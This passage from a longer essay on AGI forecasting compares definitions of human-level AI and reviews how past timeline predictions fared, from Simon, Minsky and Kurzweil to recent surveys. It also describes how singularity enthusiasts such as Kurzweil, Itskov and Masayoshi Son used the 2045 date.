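| LEAP's AGI | The system goes on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most panellists agree that it is AGI | Possible but unlikely |
| HLMI | Machines do every physical task too, more cheaply than people | Yes |
| FAOL | Machines can do the whole of every occupation more cheaply than people | Yes |
| Transformative AI | The system changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did | Yes |

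Physical work accounts for the late dates in the HLMI and FAOL rows. METR's tasks and the study by Mertens and colleagues leave out purely physical jobs, so neither shows how close a machine is to being able to change the valve. Robotics has lagged behind language models partly because robots have far less recorded experience to learn from. People who expect AI to automate research by 2028 may expect it to solve robotics soon afterwards, since designing and programming robots is largely desk work. But engineers also have to build robots, test them in real houses and make them cheaper than hiring a heating engineer, and those steps may not speed up as much.

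Cost alone probably delays AGI by years rather than decades. A system that could do a job but cost ten times a worker's wage would satisfy Legg's definition but not LEAP's or HLMI. If running costs fell threefold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for gains in training efficiency, the system would cost no more than the worker in about two years.

Adoption could take much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Electricity, for example, did little for factories until their owners reorganised the buildings and the work. If firms, courts and hospitals took 15 years to reorganise around the system of 2030, transformative AI would arrive in 2045. Bengio and colleagues point out that people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer, with at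 least 700 million using it every week by early 2026. But people can use a chatbot without their employers changing how they work. A system that could do a whole job might require less reorganisation than earlier technologies, because a firm could email it instructions as it would a remote worker. The law may still require a person to answer for the result.

The adoption argument is no reason to expect a late date for HLMI or FAOL, because both require only that automation be feasible. It also explains little of the gap between the LEAP experts and the AI Futures Project. Both forecast when machines will outperform skilled professionals at desk work, but the experts' answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039, while the AI Futures Project gives 35% to 65% before 2028. LEAP's conditions about price and a majority vote might account for a few years of the gap. Timing accounts for some of the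 rest, because the panel answered in April and May 2026, six months before METR's report on Anthropic. The remaining disagreement is about capability, particularly whether AI will soon be as good at work that is hard to check as it already is at mathematics.

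## How past forecasts have fared

Forecasters who disagree about what AI will soon be able to do mostly look at the same test results, so their past accuracy might help show whom to believe. People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and the dates that have passed were all too early. In the past few years, though, most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

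### Simon, Minsky and Good

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, made the best-known failed forecast when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the sentence to 1965, and AGIRecord's *simon-1965* traces it to Simon's book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked many early forecasts in context for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The twenty years ran out in 1980 or 1985, when machines could do only a small part of human work.

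Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the same passage says that people would keep some jobs. Simon expected firms to use machines where their advantage over people was greatest, and to leave people jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But he was describing which jobs would be worth automating. His claim about what machines would be technically able to do had no exceptions, and it was wrong, because in 1985 no machine could do a heating engineer's job at any price.

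Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, that deadline passed in 1997. People often attribute a bolder forecast to him, probably wrongly. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found plain errors elsewhere in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

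Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

These men were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. In the survey Michie published in 1973, 27% of the computer scientists expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, Michie seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so many in the middle group may have chosen "50 years", which meant 2022. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, those who chose 50 years will have been wrong by about a decade, a fairly small error for a forecast made that far ahead.

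### Ninety-five published dates

Famous quotations are a poor sample of what forecasters believed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. To compare them, Armstrong reduced each to a single year:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint.
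- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the source reported the opinions of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If the forecaster gave a date only for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he used it unchanged.

Some phrases were hard to interpret. "Within thirty years" could mean a range, with its midpoint 15 years away, or an end date 30 years away.

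The forecasts often differed by fifty years or more. The most common prediction was that human-level AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make a researcher's work sound important, but too far away for anyone to prove it wrong during the researcher's career.

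Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AGI will arrive. They had a theoretical reason to expect this. People learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody who predicts AGI gets that feedback. They also distinguished "grind", work that people already know how to do, from new insight. Studios can estimate roughly when a video game will be ready because most of the work is grind, but nobody knows how many new insights AGI requires.

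The comparison between experts and others was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument, not whether the forecaster was an expert. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and two others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

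Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his results.

| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although each is small. AGI researchers gave dates much like those of futurists, while other AI researchers were more cautious. This difference removes the evidence that AI researchers forecast just like everybody else, but it doesn't show which group is right.

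AI Impacts also cleaned the data, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by one person within ten years and some other entries, and added some that were missing, which left 65 predictions. It also read the wording differently, taking "within 100 years" to mean that AI would probably exist in 100 years, whereas Armstrong might have recorded 50 years. The median year by which forecasters thought AI more likely than not was 2037, compared with 2030 by Armstrong's method.

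People who volunteered forecasts in public gave dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Those with a surprising forecast probably have more reason to publish it. The people who published dates were therefore not typical of the field, which matters for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in the collection came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He also found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973.

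### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

Another popular theory is that people predict that wonderful technologies will arrive just before their own deaths. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed that colleagues who expected to copy their minds into computers gave dates close to their own seventieth birthdays. Individual examples are easy to find. Minsky was 33 when he said in 1961 that machines might surpass people "within our lifetime", and Kurzweil, who hopes to live to see the singularity he forecasts for 2045, will be 97 that year.

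Armstrong and Sotala tested the theory on 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate. Only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions were spread evenly over the sixty years centred on that date, about 17% would fall in the ten-year window, so the result is not far above chance.

AI Impacts also tested the theory that people choose dates to fit their own lifetimes. If they did, older forecasters should predict shorter waits, so age and waiting time should have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero. Hope may still influence some forecasters, but it does not explain the dates in general.

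### How Moravec's dates moved

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his forecasts had changed over thirty years.

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine he had in mind | When it would be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer built with the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
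| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's forecast date slipped by about forty years between 1974 and the mid-1980s. He had first estimated what a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could achieve, but nobody funded one. He then estimated when the necessary computing would be cheap, and the date settled near 2030. It stayed there even though he later required ten times the computing at a tenth of the price, because prices had begun to fall faster than he had assumed.

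His early forecasts therefore failed mainly because he misjudged how much people would spend. His later ones avoided this error by relying on ordinary consumer prices. All four forecasts were about hardware, though. His adviser John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, thought that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed a few Newtons and Einsteins. Muehlhauser quotes a 1977 article in which McCarthy estimated that the breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years". That range reflected the uncertainty but was too wide to help anyone plan.

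### Kurzweil's 86%

Kurzweil has often cited his record as a reason to trust his forecasts. In an interview with Fortune (2017), he mentioned his own 150-page paper, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), which found that 86% of his 147 predictions for 2009 had been correct. In it, he graded the predictions from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within the next year or two.

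He interpreted his predictions generously. The book had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, including rings and earrings. He marked this correct because people carried smartphones in their pockets and wore small music players as pins. He also marked correct a prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, because he counted cameras and music players as computers.

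Even the number of predictions depends on who counts them. The science journalist John Rennie reports in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* that Kurzweil had earlier counted 108 predictions for 2009 in the same book and considered 102 of them correct or essentially correct. Rennie's larger complaint is that the clearest successes were often unoriginal. Kurzweil gets credit for predicting in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks, but by 1987 the French already had almost three million terminals, which they used to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

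Other people have graded Kurzweil much more harshly. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided his predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers judged on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order to avoid favouring the book's early chapters. A second group of volunteers graded the predictions separately. Years later, 34 volunteers judged the book's predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports their results.

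| Who graded | Predictions for | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 later volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

An article repeating the 86% figure for the accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions linked to a Wikipedia list of them as evidence. The software engineer Dan Luu checked that list and found that only 7% of the predictions were accurate.

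These percentages measure skill only roughly, because some predictions are much easier than others. Kurzweil wrote, for example, that long-distance traffic would use intelligent roads but most local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half the credit for a prediction that had failed. Armstrong thought even 30% was well above chance for claims this specific. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself.

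A good score on these predictions would do little to support the 2045 date. Most of them concerned consumer products about ten years ahead, and versions of some were already on sale. A person can foresee lighter laptops without knowing when machines will match human intelligence or how to connect a brain to the cloud. The volunteers also gave Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 lower scores than those for 2009. The comparison is rough because different people judged different statements, but it suggests that his predictions are less accurate the further ahead he looks, and 2045 was forty years away when he chose it.

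The reasons Kurzweil's forecasts failed are more relevant than his score. Luu thinks he went wrong by expecting growth to accelerate in almost every field. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that human lifespan was rising by almost half a year every year and would rise by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu found that life expectancy was rising by 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil based this forecast on the same law of accelerating returns that he used for his 2045 forecast, although the evidence for accelerating growth was much better for computers than for lifespans.

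Some evidence also favours Kurzweil. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that his predictions about software, such as speech recognition and machine translation, had done much better than those about hardware and biology. Many of the software predictions came true only in the late 2010s, when someone extrapolating from 1999 methods would not have expected them. His forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 is also about software. If a machine first passes in 2033, he will lose his bet with Kapor, but he has written that he would still consider the forecast "essentially correct".

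### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, in a comparison that included his own forecasts. He had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members, but progress still exceeded several of his forecasts.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
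|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
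| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast, from AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, missed by 28 years. Its respondents expected such a solution about twelve years after their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although machines that do every task better than people should be good at mathematics too.

Forecasts by leaders of AI companies were slightly too early. Todd estimates that developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, was also fairly accurate. Events moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. But it underestimated the revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026, forecasting $38 billion a year when Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion.

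Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he was unsure whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. At the pace that doubles a score from 2% to 4%, a score of 10% would next reach about 20%, not 12%. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd has an interest in the result, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but the test results and revenue figures in the table do not depend on his judgement.

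Forecasters who already expected rapid progress did better. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, most of whom had heard about the survey from a newsletter or social media posts on AI. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills (62% forecast, 82% actual), and overestimated the result on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (88% forecast, 81% actual).

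Their forecasts of AI revenue and public concern were less accurate than their forecasts of test results. Although they thought AI might soon transform the world, they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue rate of only $16 billion a year, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

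The Forecasting Research Institute has also started to check its 2022 tournament. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 questions out of 172 with known outcomes, on subjects including AI, bioweapons, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. This is consistent with Todd's finding that superforecasters did worse on AI, because most of the subjects were not AI. But it gives no general reason to prefer either group's view of AGI, and the experts gave AGI by 2050 more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did.

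### From short forecasts to long ones

No AGI forecast has yet come true, and the only ones that have clearly failed are those whose dates have passed. The record may therefore be less one-sided than it looks. Suppose that in 1970 ten people each predicted a different year for AGI: 1980, 1990 and so on up to 2070. If AGI arrives in 2030, one of them will have been right, five too early and four too late. But anyone checking in 2026 would find five failures, all too early, and no evidence against the other five. The failures of Simon and Good show that confident early dates can be badly wrong, but not that forecasters as a whole expect AGI too soon.

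Accuracy over a year or two is also weak evidence about accuracy over decades. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores for 2025 than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results gave no reason to prefer either group's dates. Forecasters can also disagree, as Lifland and Erdil do, about how much progress towards HLMI a high score indicates, and another year of accurate test forecasts would not settle that.

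Changes in forecasts can reveal a problem before AGI arrives. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2030 can allow at most a 2% chance that she will ever raise that figure to 50%. If AGI arrives in half the cases where she says 50%, a 2% chance of saying it already accounts for her full 1%. The median superforecaster gave 1% in 2022, and by mid-2026 the Metaculus community gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by November 2030. These were different people answering different questions, but the size of the gap suggests that the 1% was far too low or that the later figure is far too high.

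A smaller change can be reasonable. The probability superforecasters give to AGI by about mid-century has risen from 20.5% in 2022 to about 40%. A well-calibrated forecaster who starts at 20.5% could have as much as an even chance of later reaching 40%.

The waiting times are harder to defend. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to about 17 over eight years. On Metaculus, the expected wait for general AI fell from about 50 years to four over six years. If the latest dates are roughly right, the earlier medians were decades too late and therefore poorly calibrated. But forecasters whose forecasts have been too late for years can overcorrect and predict dates that are too early.

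## How enthusiasts have used the dates

Many people have planned their lives and investments around these forecasts before learning how accurate they are. A specific year is easier to plan around than a belief that AGI may arrive at some point this century. People who look forward to the singularity have come to treat 2045 almost as a scheduled date. Somebody who believes it will come that year can work out how old she will be, how long her money has to last and how much time she has to prepare.

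### Staying alive until 2045

Kurzweil has personal reasons to care about the date. His father died of heart disease at 58, and he developed type 2 diabetes himself at 35. Lev Grossman, who profiled him in Time (2011), wrote that his aim was to stay alive until the singularity, when intelligent machines could take over the problem of ageing. Kurzweil (2024), in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, describes the route:

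1. During the 2020s, AI helps to discover drugs and better nutrition. These don't cure ageing, but they keep many people alive for the next step.
2. By around 2030, the "most diligent and informed people" reach longevity escape velocity, when medicine adds more than a year to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passes.
3. In the 2030s, tiny robots in the blood destroy germs, adjust hormones and do the work of failing organs. By the end of the decade they have largely overcome disease and ageing.
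4. In the mid-2040s, people whose brains are connected to the cloud can back up their minds.

He calls these stages bridges, because each has to keep people alive only until the next is ready.

To reach escape velocity, medicine must add more than one year to a person's remaining life expectancy every year. Suppose a man can expect to live ten more years. If medicine adds 0.3 years every year, the rate at which Luu found life expectancy rising worldwide, his remaining time shrinks by 0.7 years annually and runs out after about 14 years. If medicine adds 1.1 years every year, his remaining time grows. Medical progress would therefore have to become more than three times as fast, and probably faster still for the old, because part of the worldwide gain comes from fewer deaths among children.

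At a festival in 2024, somebody asked Kurzweil whether anyone in the audience would live for 500 years, and he answered "Absolutely". Even if ageing stopped, people would still die of accidents, violence and infections. If everyone had a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from such causes each year, about 61% would survive for 500 years. His answer is therefore plausible if ageing ends, but it is doubtful that this will happen in time for that audience.

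Kurzweil has followed his own advice. O'Keefe (2007), in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, reported that he took 230 supplement pills a day, which supplied about a fifth of his calories, and had weekly infusions. By 2024 he was down to 80 pills a day, according to TIME. If he dies too early, he wants future machines to scan his frozen body and recreate him. He also plans to have his father recreated from 50 boxes of papers and belongings, DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew him.

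He also earns money from these ideas. O'Keefe reports that he charged $25,000 a speech and gave 40 in a year, which comes to $1 million, and that he co-owned a company selling longevity supplements. This gives him a reason to want people to believe the forecast, but he presumably believes it himself, since he takes 230 pills a day.

Kurzweil's dates for longer life have done worse than his dates for AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, recalls that in 2009 he expected technology to be able to return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024, which it could not do. In 2024 he put longevity escape velocity at 2029 or 2030. Gefen's *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026) reports that by July 2026, when he was 78, he had moved it to around 2032. Even a delay of two or three years matters at his age. In a New York Times profile reprinted by the NZ Herald, Kurzweil remembers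 explaining escape velocity to his 98-year-old aunt, who asked him to hurry up with it and died two weeks later.

### The year on the cover of Time

The date reached a mass audience in February 2011, when *Time* published Grossman's article "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* noted that the article was on the cover of the American, European, Asian and South Pacific editions, and called this the singularity's most mainstream endorsement to that point.

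Grossman's article was more careful than its title. He called the singularity "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth", but also reported that many people thought it nonsense and included the biologist Dennis Bray's doubt that electronics could match the complexity of living cells. People who saw only the cover saw the year and the promise without these doubts. The promise also simplified Kurzweil's forecast, in which the healthiest people stop dying of old age well before 2045.

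Grossman described a forecast and a movement whose members called themselves singularitarians. Some of them had started to build institutions. They held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where life extension was the most popular topic after AI in 2010.

### A university and a timetable

Peter Diamandis, a doctor and promoter of private space flight, had the idea for Singularity University while reading Kurzweil's 2005 book, according to Scientific American's *Singularity University*. He and Kurzweil launched it in 2009 with Pete Worden, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center. Google was a founding sponsor, and NASA leased the university its campus. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009) describes the university's aim as using fast-moving technologies to solve "humanity's grandest challenges".

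Singularity University offered a nine-week summer course for $25,000. AVNetwork's *Silicon Valley’s Singularity University Has Some Serious Reality Problems* quotes a Bloomberg report that 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in the first class. In 2012 the university began converting into a for-profit company, which increasingly ran conferences and seminars for executives.

Bloomberg Businessweek's *Silicon Valley’s Singularity University has lost Google funding* (2018) reported allegations that a teacher at Singularity University had sexually assaulted a former student and that the university had discriminated against a member of staff. It also reported that an executive had stolen more than $15,000. The university had suspended its summer course and dismissed 14 of its roughly 170 staff after Google withdrew its money. Vivek Wadhwa, who had run the faculty until 2013, said, "It's lost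 its soul." Singularity University replied that many of the accusations concerned a predecessor organisation and people who had since left, and that Google had only reduced its funding for the course. The university raised $32 million from investors in 2018, but the next year its chief executive left and it announced more job cuts.

The university's founders used the 2045 forecast mainly to attract students and sponsors, and at first that worked very well. Most of what the university taught, such as how to apply new technology to energy or health, did not depend on the forecast. The university's troubles are also not evidence about when the singularity will arrive.

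Dmitry Itskov, a Russian media entrepreneur, depended on the date much more directly. In 2011 he founded the 2045 Initiative, which aims to move human minds into artificial bodies. ABC News' *Human Immortality in 33 Years Claims Dmitry Itskov's 2045 Initiative* (2012) lists these stages:

| Deadline | What the project would achieve |
|---|---|
| 2020–2025 | Transplant a dying person's brain into an artificial body |
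| 2030–2035 | Transfer a dying person's personality into an artificial brain |
| 2040–2045 | Create a body that is a hologram |

Itskov put his own money into the project, started a political party called Evolution 2045 and held international congresses. In July 2012 he wrote to the 1,266 people on the Forbes list of billionaires, asking them to fund the research. Popular Science's *Billionaires* (2012) describes the letter as an offer of immortality.

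The deadline for the brain transplant passed at the end of 2025, and nobody has performed one. The even ten-year spacing suggests that Itskov worked backwards from 2045 instead of estimating how long each stage would take. Kurzweil could at least point to decades of falling computer prices, but there was no comparable record of progress in transplanting brains, so a sponsor had no way to judge whether 2025 was realistic.

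### SoftBank's thirty years

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has put far more money behind the forecast than Kurzweil or Itskov. In 2016 SoftBank bought the British chip designer ARM for $31 billion, selling shares in Alibaba and two games companies to help pay for it. Son was also raising a $100 billion investment fund, later called the Vision Fund. He justified both by saying that the singularity, by which he meant computers surpassing the human brain, would come within 30 years. According to VentureBeat, he told reporters that he invests for 20 or 50 years rather than 5.

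The forecast could justify a very wide range of investments, but even a perfectly accurate date for superintelligence would not have helped Son value an office-sharing company such as WeWork. BloombergQuint (2017) reported that by July 2017 the fund had backed indoor farming and software for mobile robots. Fortune (2024) reported that SoftBank also lost billions on WeWork, and that the Vision Fund lost a then-record $27 billion in the year to March 2022.

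His dates have since moved much closer.

| When Son spoke | AGI | Singularity or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | No date | By 2046 |
| October 2023 | By 2033 | About 2043 |
| June 2024 | 2027–2029 | About 2034 |
| June 2026 | No date | By 2028 |

His definition of AGI also changed. In October 2023, CNN (2023) reported that he expected AGI to be ten times as intelligent as all human beings put together. By June 2024, he described it as perhaps ten times smarter than humans and expected superintelligence to be 10,000 times smarter, according to *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade* (Robson, 2024).

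In 2026 Son said that his ten-year forecast for superintelligence had been deliberately cautious. Quartz (2026) quotes him as saying that he had privately expected it in four years, in 2028. If so, only his public forecast changed between 2024 and 2026, and outsiders can't safely assume that he believes any of his public dates.

Whatever date he has forecast, Son has concluded that SoftBank should invest enormous sums now. When he expected the singularity in 30 years, he said investors had to be patient about losses. In June 2026, when he expected superintelligence in two years, he argued that the next few years would matter far more than "what might happen a decade or so from now" (Fortune, 2026). An investor could reasonably want to buy early in both cases. But Son's conclusion stayed the same when his forecast changed by 18 years, so the forecast was probably not his main reason for it.

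SoftBank's financial target is surprisingly modest for a company that expects superintelligence by 2028. In *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) aims to increase the value of its holdings, minus debt, from 74 trillion yen to 1 quadrillion yen by 2042. That requires growth of about 18% a year, compared with about 22% a year for the 25-fold rise he reports over the previous 16 years. Son is therefore planning for slower growth after superintelligence than before it, although large companies usually do find it harder to keep growing quickly.

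### From faster computers to better lives

Kurzweil connects computing to medicine by arguing that biology is becoming an information technology and will therefore improve at the same exponential rate. His favourite example is the Human Genome Project, which had read only 1% of the genome after seven of its fifteen years. Critics thought it would fail, but the share read needed only seven more doublings to reach the whole genome.

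Faster machines can speed up the reading of DNA because that is a measurement, but a treatment for ageing has to work in people, and researchers must wait for them to age at the usual speed. Kurzweil expects that by the end of the 2020s simulated patients will provide some of the key evidence in hours. But doctors could trust a simulation of ageing only after checking its predictions against real patients, and for the first treatments that would take years. Gefen reports that most work on slowing ageing is still in cells, animals or early human studies, and that much of it concerns particular diseases rather than ageing in general.

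Kurzweil also cites the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. According to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *İnsanlar artık yaşlanmayacak*, he points out that scientists designed one of them in two days and that it was on the market ten months later. This was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but the steps after the design took about 150 times as long as the design, so an AI that designed the next vaccine in seconds would shorten the process by only about two days.

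A proven treatment helps only the people who get it. Doctors have known how to cure tuberculosis for decades, yet Sözcü notes that it remains one of the deadliest infectious diseases. Kurzweil answers the objection that only the rich will be able to afford longer lives by pointing to the mobile phone, which worked poorly and was expensive thirty years ago and now belongs to billions of people. Falling prices may well spread some treatments in the same way. But thirty years is too long for somebody who is already 75, and even an affordable treatment may require a clinic, a correct diagnosis and months of care.

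More capable machines also do not necessarily lead to shared wealth. In 2007 Kurzweil expected poverty, disease and reliance on fossil fuels to be "a thing of the past" by the time a child born that year graduated from college, around 2029. Progress in AI has kept much closer to his schedule than progress on any of those three problems. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA, told The New York Times that people who expect AI to solve every problem are not looking at their causes. For example, a family may be poor because of a war or because it owns no land, and a better computer does not directly change either.

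Son forecasts the income of AI companies but not how people will share it. In July 2026 he said the world would need to invest $5 trillion a year in AI by 2040, a sum he called a "rounding error" if AI revenue made up 20% of world output. Nairametrics' *AI will require $5 trillion in annual investment by 2040* (2026) notes that he did not explain how he calculated the $5 trillion. If world output were $200 trillion by then, a 20% share would be $40 trillion and the investment would be an eighth of that, which is affordable but too large to be a rounding error. Consumers might gain a great deal from this spending, or most of the gains might go to the computers' owners.

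The date forecast for AGI is at best the earliest date for its benefits. Anyone relying on AGI to save their life in 2045 needs it to arrive on time and medical advances to follow immediately.

### A religion for engineers?

Critics have long compared the singularity to the Rapture, when some evangelical Christians believe Jesus will take the faithful to heaven. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* repeats the nickname "rapture of the geeks". Believers in both expect a great transformation, an end to death, and perhaps the return of the dead, and they think people who prepare have the best chance of taking part. Kapor, who bet against Kurzweil on the Turing test, told O'Keefe that the idea came from a "religious impulse", whatever numbers Kurzweil produced, and called it "intelligent design for the IQ 140 people".

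Kurzweil replies that his outlook is about mathematics, not religion. He thinks his critics underestimate exponential growth because human intuition evolved to expect steady change. He also argues that people invented religion largely to cope with death, and now resist longer lives because they have put so much effort into accepting death. Other singularitarians add that people have to build the singularity themselves, whereas religious believers wait for God to act.

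The comparison with religion does not refute the forecast, because a hope that resembles a religious one can still come true. People wanted to fly for thousands of years before anyone could. It would be more damaging if believers kept the forecast from being proved wrong, as some religious groups have done by choosing a new date when the world did not end.

On that test, Kurzweil's AI forecasts do fairly well. He has kept the dates 2029 and 2045 for more than twenty years, and a failure in 2029 would be reasonably clear even if he called the forecast "essentially correct". His longevity forecasts do worse, because their dates have slipped and, as he said himself in 2013, nobody could ever confirm that he had become immortal.

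Some of the religious language now comes from an investor. At SoftBank's shareholders' meeting in June 2026, Son said that calling the boom a bubble was "blasphemy against AI", according to The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI says SoftBanks Son*. He may have been joking, but an investor needs to be able to ask whether shares are overpriced, even if superintelligence is coming.

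### When 2045 began to look cautious

Kurzweil used to be the extreme optimist. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati recalled "polite snickers" when Kurzweil repeated his forecasts at a gathering of leading AI researchers in 2006. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks led to today's systems, also dismissed Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029, but by 2024 thought it "no longer looks so silly".

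By then, others were forecasting earlier dates than Kurzweil. He told Science Friday in 2024 that most people now expected human-level AI before 2029 and that they were probably right, though he saw no reason to change his date. Mezha.Media's *SoftBank CEO says AGI will appear “much sooner” than he thought* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said AGI could appear as early as 2026. Compared with company leaders' forecasts of AGI within a few years, 2045 sounds conservative, although the LEAP experts' conditional median is 2050.

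The comparison is partly misleading, because Kurzweil's date for AGI is 2029. His 2045 date is for the singularity, which also requires safe ways of connecting brains to computers. That may be why faster progress in AI has not led him to bring it forward. In October 2026, *„Profetul” singularității*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, still reported both dates.

The argument for optimism has changed with the dates. Kurzweil showed audiences a chart of computer prices and advised them to look after their health. Son tells shareholders that an AI model is already designing OpenAI's next one and that SoftBank must own the chips, data centres and robots that superintelligence will need. OpenAI would not discuss unreleased models with Quartz, but said its engineers had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to help develop that model. This is more direct evidence about AI than a price chart,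 and a forecast of superintelligence within two years is much easier to test than one for 2045.

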